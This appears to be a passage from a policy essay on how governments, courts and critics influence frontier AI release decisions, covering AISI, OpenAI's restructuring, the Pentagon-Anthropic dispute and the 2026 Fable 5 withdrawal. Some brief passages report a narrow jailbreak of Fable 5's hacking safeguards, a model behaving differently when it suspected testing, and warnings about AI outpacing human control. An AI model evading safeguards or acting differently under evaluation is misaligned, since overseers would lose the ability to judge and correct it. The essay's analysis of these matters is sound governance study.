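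Giving status seems to have worked best so far, if Narayan's account is right. He said a recent summit with King Charles III got ministers and technology executives talking and secured the breakthrough. Britain gives up little by offering a royal invitation, and few other countries can offer an equivalent, so it fits Emerson's description very well. The evidence is thin, however. The Telegraph, which broke the story, credited lobbying by Narayan himself, and Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported no immediate comment from the White House or the companies. The American reviews of the September models may also have been finished by then, in which case the US gave up little by changing course.

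A coalition could last longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, and Britain plans to make common standards for frontier AI the main theme of its G20 presidency. Developers would find it much harder to refuse a group of rich markets than Britain alone. But the members would have to act together, and each would be tempted to accept a private deal. Britain has just accepted one, keeping early access for itself through good relations with Washington. It now has less reason to join France or Japan in demanding access for everyone, and they have less reason to trust it.

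The Commons committee's proposal for compulsory access would make AISI rely less on companies' goodwill, but companies would comply only as far as they valued the British market.

Meanwhile, Britain could agree to test models after the United States, which in Emerson's terms is only cost reduction. Suppose AISI needs 20 days to test a model, the developer allows 30 days for both reviews before launch, and the American review takes 15. AISI then has 15 days and must drop a quarter of its work. If the American review takes all 30 days, AISI doesn't get the model until launch day.

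### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit business under the non-profit's control. In 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop a transaction that misuses charitable assets. OpenAI therefore sought the consent of Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it was based.

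OpenAI badly needed that consent because the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had agreed to invest up to $40 billion, could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. No one else could give the consent. An early version of the plan would have ended the non-profit's control of the business, but OpenAI dropped that idea in May 2025 after discussions with both offices.

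In October 2025 both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve on the board. The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

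The two officials made the committee's authority to delay a release harder to take away. OpenAI had already announced that authority in September 2024, but as a company policy, and the officials turned it into a promise to officials who can go to court. They also seem to have kept the non-profit in control, which was probably the larger concession.

Neither attorney general can halt a release through these terms, because the committee makes that decision. The committee's independence is limited. When the agreement took effect, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The terms required the foundation to have at least one more such director within a year.

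The officials had the most leverage just before they agreed to OpenAI's new structure. Afterwards, they could only enforce the conditions of the agreement. Before it agrees, an authority in this position should ask for anything it will want later, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next models will be able to do.

California, in turn, needed OpenAI to stay in the state. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the company's executives had discussed leaving, though OpenAI said it had no such plans. When Bonta announced the agreement, he listed a commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had secured. Lindblom described this kind of dependence, in which governments rely on businesses for jobs and investment.

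### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A release decision includes who may use a model and with what safeguards, and the US Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over both. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out much of the history that both sides accept. The military had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for how AI would change surveillance.

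On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions it had placed on the department's use. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national security.

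Those threats imply opposite views of whether the military depends on Anthropic. Excluding the company makes sense if the military can replace Claude, but compelling it to supply Claude makes sense if the military cannot. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, treated the contradiction as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage.

A defender of the department could answer that a supplier can be both important and unreliable, and that this is the most dangerous combination. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor means no harm. I think this is the best argument for the government's worry, but it applies to every supplier of a closed model, so it does not by itself justify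 singling out Anthropic.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it under two laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the arguments that followed. The Justice Department said Anthropic's restrictions left the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. It also said the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for those views, had given it no chance to respond, and had praised Claude until the dispute began.

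The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that once the military had installed Claude, the company could not access it or technically enforce its usage rules. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

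Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". But the courts disagree about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the refused contract term prompted the designation and that Anthropic's public advocacy played no part in it.

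For now, an injunction from the California court blocks the broader measures, but the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

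Neither side has had to give in, because both had alternatives. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most 0.25% of that. The designation put much more money at risk than the agreement was worth, because other contractors also dropped Claude. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, but no court has confirmed that figure.

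The Pentagon could turn to other developers, but it could not stop relying on Anthropic immediately. It required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use Claude. Judge Lin noted that in August the government was still discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Anthropic also had many supporters in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These supporters were not quite a coalition in Emerson's sense, because none of them controlled anything the Pentagon needed. A joint refusal by the main developers would have been much stronger, but according to Hegseth, the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

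The department had some power over Anthropic by Dahl's test, because Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The department's threats had not changed Anthropic's position on the remaining two by late November. The threats may have had more effect on other developers, which have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

### Boeing's inspectors

The Pentagon could at least judge for itself whether Claude was useful. A safety regulator may depend on a company even to know how dangerous its model is, and legal power over the model does not give the regulator that knowledge.

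The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers in the United States. This gives the FAA gatekeeping power, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that bringing all delegated work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

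The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilots asking for it. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA engineers did not learn of this until after the first crash. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

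In 2020 the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

Under delegation, the checkers acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them. By Emerson's principle, Boeing therefore had more power over them than the FAA did. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

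Delegation was only part of the cause. The FAA had delegated for decades while flying became much safer, and it also made a serious mistake of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China and the European Union both grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. Other regulators can therefore offer an alternative judgement when the one closest to the company hesitates.

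Frontier developers do most of the testing of their own models, and a regulator that had to approve releases would probably rely on their results for much of its work, at least at first. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in who does the checks it delegates to them. Similar measures would cost an AI regulator less than taking over all the tests.

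### Does mutual dependence cancel out?

Governments and developers need each other, but Emerson argued that mutual dependence does not prevent one side from having power over the other. He distinguished a relationship's power advantage, which is the difference between the two actors' power, from its cohesion, which is the average of their dependence.

Suppose a developer would delay a launch by up to 30 days to keep a government's business, and the government would give up as much as 30 days of testing to get the model for its own defences. Neither has an advantage, but each has considerable influence over the other. The launch date might then depend on who asks first or who is readier to risk a quarrel. If both figures were zero, there would still be no advantage on either side, but neither could get anything from the other, and the developer would follow its own plan.

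The objection is partly right about threats. A developer may doubt that the Pentagon will stop using its model if doing so would also harm the Pentagon. But strong mutual dependence does not guarantee restraint. Hegseth carried out his threat, and this harmed both sides.

Adding up each side's needs also doesn't show who holds the leverage and when. The Department of War could offer Anthropic contracts, but it wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. A testing institute that wanted more safeguards could not use the department's leverage to get them, and the department might oppose it. The attorneys general had great leverage over OpenAI for some months in 2025, but they did not test its models. Dependence can delay a dangerous release only if the officials who know about the danger control something the developer needs at the time, or persuade someone who does.

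## Prestige: the influence of a trusted judgement

Officials who control nothing that a developer needs may still change a release decision if their prestige leads people with influence over the decision to accept their judgement. Prestige differs from expertise, because a body may know something without being believed. Suppose two institutes test a model equally well and both report that it can break into hospital networks. If the developer's board fixes the problem after hearing from the first institute but asks the second for more evidence, the first has more prestige, though their expertise is equal.

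Popularity is also different from prestige. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but few of them would accept OpenAI's word on the safety of its next model just because they use ChatGPT. A body that most voters have never heard of can have great prestige among ministers or engineers, who may be the people who matter in a release decision.

### Carpenter's theory of reputation

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) asks how the American drug regulator, the FDA, gained so much power over a very rich industry. Much of his answer is its reputation, by which he means the beliefs that various audiences hold about what the agency can do and what it stands for. Companies, doctors, judges and patients may all hold different beliefs. He divides reputation into four dimensions:

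- Performance: does the agency get results, such as keeping dangerous drugs off the market?
- Morality: are its aims good and its staff honest?
- Procedure: does it follow proper rules when it decides?
- Technical skill: do its staff have the scientific ability that the job needs?

These can conflict. An agency that rushes out a warning may improve its performance and damage its name for following procedure.

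Carpenter also distinguishes gatekeeping power from directive and conceptual power. Directive power is the ability to order others to do things and punish them if they refuse. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the terms and methods that others use. For example, companies around the world test drugs in the three phases that the FDA wrote into its rules, even where it has no authority.

A good reputation strengthens all three. A company that thinks the FDA's scientists are usually right has less reason to sue, and a judge is more likely to defer to them. But an agency that protects its reputation may be too cautious. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims can testify to Congress, while patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify.

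### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected that the evidence of safety was inadequate.

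Kelsey and two colleagues thought the evidence was poor and many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than studies. In November, as the 60 days were running out, she told the company its application was incomplete. The company had to resubmit it, which restarted the 60 days. She kept this up for a year, while the company's representatives phoned, visited and complained to her superiors.

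In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had numb and tingling hands and feet after long use of thalidomide. She asked the company about nerve damage, and in May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had no good evidence to give her. In earlier research on malaria drugs, she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down a drug that adult rabbits could.

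That November the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug within days, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its American application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States. Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors there for trials that did not need the agency's consent.

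Few Americans knew about this until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill, which by then had been much weakened. Both houses passed a stronger version without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA to approve it rather than for a deadline to pass. The agency also gained control over trials.

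Prestige explains very little of the refusals themselves. Kelsey was new and unknown, and the company did not defer to her. It waited because the 1938 law required it to. In West Germany and Britain, where new drugs did not legally need official approval, thalidomide stayed on sale until the manufacturers withdrew it.

Prestige explains more of what happened afterwards. The refusals made Kelsey a national hero, and it became hard for legislators to vote against giving her agency more power. Carpenter adds that FDA staff had begun to ask whether drugs worked before the law required it, so the new law partly confirmed existing practice. The FDA started with legal power, and using it well brought prestige that helped the agency get more legal power, whereas AISI would have to start with prestige.

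### AISI's name on a system card

AISI has no directive or gatekeeping power. It has a strong reputation for technical skill, and it can draw on knowledge that private testers lack. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's 2023 case for founding it, argued that only governments could run some evaluations, because national-security tests require very sensitive information. AISI also has a reputation for independence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes its researchers as free from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. AISI is weakest on procedure, since no statute sets out when it must test a model, what it must publish or how a company can challenge its findings.

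The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI was becoming a blueprint for other governments, and that rules the Trump administration was considering had some similarities to its approach. This influence is conceptual power in Carpenter's sense, though it did not protect AISI's early access to models that September.

Developers also use AISI's name. They publish a system card with most frontier models, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a summary of AISI's findings. The testers saw much less bad behaviour than in earlier Claude models, but the model also remarked far more often that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret. The same month, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its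 safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

The developer gets free expert work and a statement from a body that does not profit from sales. AISI sees the model early, and readers learn that a leading company takes its findings seriously. A drawback for AISI is that customers may read "AISI tested this model" as "AISI approved it", although it never approves models. The developer also controls its own card and can decide how prominently an awkward finding appears there. An institute that can publish its own account has some protection against this. CAISI lost that protection when the White House stopped its publications.

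Ministers make similar use of the institute. After news in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports. The reply showed that AISI still had access to one company's best model. The spokesperson did not say what the tests had found or whether OpenAI had changed anything because of them.

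### The letter to the prime minister

AISI had been cautious about giving policy advice. When it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the government stressed that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, and that the safeguards of every system it tested could still be bypassed. In January 2026 the government still held that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by AISI's findings (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records the exchange in the House of Lords).

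On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

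The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the evidence in the letter. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did almost six working days' worth of work every day, up from half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors argued that even partial automation is dangerous. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and an error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

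They also warned that officials might not learn what a model in internal use can do until very late, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own safety limits. The directors promised draft standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management within weeks, but these would be voluntary.

The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments, and that shortages of computing power and training data might slow progress. Anthropic had published the 26% figure itself in September, but no prime minister had read its announcement to Parliament. AISI's prestige may have lain in ministers trusting it to report the companies' numbers.

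Burnham read passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November, and had AISI publish it that afternoon. The letter also attracted attention abroad. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) introduced AISI to Danish readers as the people who know most about AI safety in the world.

### The letter or the cyberattack?

The letter reached Burnham during another crisis, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The DWP disclosed on Saturday 28 November that the attack had forced it to take services offline. Burnham told the MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

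10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the government's response, much of which concerns the attack:

| Measure | Likeliest cause | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the DWP attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | The attack | No |
| Amendment promising a review of whether the cyber bill should cover government services | The attack | No |
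| New cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Unclear; probably both | No |
| AISI's draft international standards, before the G20 meeting in Miami | The letter, or AISI's existing plans | No |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, for the G20 summit in November 2027 | An existing plan for the G20, made more urgent by both | Not yet, if ever |
| £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services | The earlier Budget | No |

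The attack does not easily explain why Burnham spoke about recursive self-improvement, since hackers can break into a ministry with AI tools that lack that ability. The letter could explain it, but so could his conversations with developers. He spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter, so he was already worried or already knew what AISI was going to write.

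Other pressures had been building. Cyprus Mail reported that the Bank of England had flagged risks from frontier models the week before, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had warned of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Narayan, the AI minister, had also been lobbying his colleagues for months. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that Burnham admitted to the MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was extremely relieved that he had done so.

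In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough credits both the attack and the letter with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. That seems about right, since the attack gave him a reason to act that week, and the letter gave him a broader danger to talk about and an authority to quote. By Dahl's test, the letter probably had some power over what the prime minister said, and perhaps over the creation of the committee.

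Its effect on developers was much smaller. By early December Britain had no new power over releases, and no government-backed frontier AI bill was before Parliament. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on the same day as Burnham's appearance, but it is unlikely to have changed its training schedule because of a letter sent the day before.

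### The developers' own prestige

Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were, and what governments should be doing. The last question invites companies to help write the rules for their own products, but it is also sensible, because few people know more about the subject. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI, and a minister with no scientific training will naturally give his opinion great weight.

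A reputation for safety brings a different kind of influence. Listeners may trust a developer more when it warns that its own technology is dangerous, because the warning seems to go against its interests. On 30 November Anthropic's Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If legislators start drafting from that range, Anthropic will already have influenced the law.

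Such a reputation is easy to damage. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic the highest grade in its July 2025 safety index, though only a C+. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed on the stock exchange, the group published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. The company's own staff had raised doubts in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were not acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe.

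People who move between government and AI developers also carry prestige with them. AISI lists Jade Leung as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She came from OpenAI, where she had led governance work. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Seven months later he told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI to run its work with governments.

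Hiring from developers is one of the few ways regulators can get people who know how frontier models work, and a recruit may be tougher on a former employer because she knows where to look. Moves from regulators to developers are harder to defend on those grounds. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it, even if it never offers one.

### Cultural capture

James Kwak, an American legal scholar, described a subtler influence in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis", a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on regulatory capture. Regulators may come to favour an industry's views without bribes, threats or hopes of a job, because they have absorbed its way of thinking. They sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Kwak describes three ways in which this can happen:

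- Identity: regulators more readily accept the views of people they regard as members of their own group.
- Status: they defer to people who seem more successful or more intelligent.
- Relationships: they give more weight to people they know and will meet again.

His example is American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Many regulators shared bankers' education and social circles, admired them and accepted that financial innovation was generally good. The theory is hard to test, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may have been influenced by it or may simply find its arguments convincing. It is also hard to reconcile with Carpenter and Moss's own standard of proof, since an industry can influence regulators this way without intending to.

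AISI meets all three conditions. Its staff share training and sometimes former employers with the people they test, developers have very high status in the field, and the institute needs good relations with them to get models. It describes itself as a start-up in government that combines public authority with the private sector's expertise and agility. Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed it in 2025, instead called its staff scientists and "not politicians" in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

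The November letter is mixed evidence of whether the institute shares the developers' outlook. Its main warning resembles what Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on 30 November, but that could be because they were all looking at the same facts. The institute also complained that outsiders often cannot check developers' safety limits, which a captured institute would have been less likely to do. However, it proposed voluntary standards as the remedy, and these suit developers better than a law would. That choice may reflect AISI's position in government more than its culture, since it has no power to write a law.

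One of Kwak's remedies is to bring regulators into regular contact with people who disagree with the industry. For AISI, such people could include hospital security staff who would have to deal with a model's attacks, or academics who doubt that self-improvement is close.

### Google and the missing model card

In a 2025 dispute, Google's critics had little power beyond prestige and public criticism. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises to the British and South Korean governments. They agreed to assess serious risks, be open about how they did so, and explain what part governments and other outsiders played.

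Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a short system card. In early April a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page card that critics found thin. It published a fuller document at the end of the month.

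In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI organised. They accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul and setting a dangerous precedent. They wanted a clear timetable for publishing safety reports, and they wanted "deployment" to mean the moment when the public can use a model, whatever the company calls the release.

Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI. The company was using the prestige of a British public body to answer British legislators. But Google also said it had given AISI the model only after the March release, so AISI's tests could not have informed the decision to launch.

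The criticism may have led Google to publish the first card earlier. Google had said it would publish the card when the model became generally available, which happened on 17 June. The card appeared 62 days earlier, after two weeks of bad press. Google may have been planning to publish sooner than its executive said, but the change of date is at least the kind of evidence Dahl's test requires.

It is harder to show that the parliamentarians' letter had any effect, because Google had already published the documents by then. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it did two things its critics had wanted: it published a model card at launch and reported that AISI had had early access. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August, and Google had agreed to sign the accompanying code of practice. Since it had to prepare safety documents for the EU anyway,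 it had little reason to keep withholding them from the public. Neither the press nor the parliamentarians got Google to delay or withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro.

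## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6, April to July 2026

In June 2026 a single letter from the US Commerce Department took an Anthropic model off the market worldwide within hours.

### What a crisis can show

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change what governments work on. He called them focusing events, meaning events that are sudden and fairly rare, and that do harm, or suggest greater harm is possible, to a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at about the same time, so officials and industry cannot settle the matter quietly first. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended years of deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act.

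John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some of these events change policy and others don't. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, and that people with a favourite proposal wait for a problem to attach it to. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the political mood shifts, and it usually closes soon, so the proposal that wins may be the one that was ready. Similarly, an authority in a hurry tends to use whatever legal power it already has, even if Congress wrote it for something else.

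Crises are also unusual cases. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year and the government openly intervenes in two. Anyone who studied only those two would greatly overestimate the government's routine power. They could also underestimate it, because a developer may change an ordinary release after a phone call from an official that never reaches the news. A crisis is better evidence of what each side can do when it tries hard, and it leaves letters and testimony that routine releases do not.

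### The White House refuses a wider release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model in cyber defence. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

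Anthropic then planned to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. On 29 April an administration official, quoted anonymously by The Edge Singapore, said that the White House opposed the plan. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government.

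According to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Anthropic honoured the refusal. He doubted that the White House had any legal right to make it, but thought Anthropic would have been unwise to go ahead anyway. By Dahl's test this was power, since the company dropped or postponed its plan after officials objected, though the means were informal. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and had good reason not to start a second dispute.

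### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers that blocked requests related to hacking. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too.

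In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for ways around these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the launch. No official seems to have confirmed this publicly.

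Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a narrower way around the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Executives at five other companies reportedly raised concerns as well. The order came after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

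Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

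### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites anonymously sourced reports of concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

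Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and concluded that the method exposed only a few simple vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The company argued that if every developer had to recall models over such a narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop.

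It did not object to recalls in principle. The same statement supported a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the question. The tests also address only part of the worry, because a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could do more harm than a bypass of GPT-5.5's. It would give access to a model that Anthropic itself called better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials who saw one narrow bypass could reasonably fear that a broader one would follow. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find some methods, and it relied on monitoring to catch those who used them.

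### The controls come off in two steps

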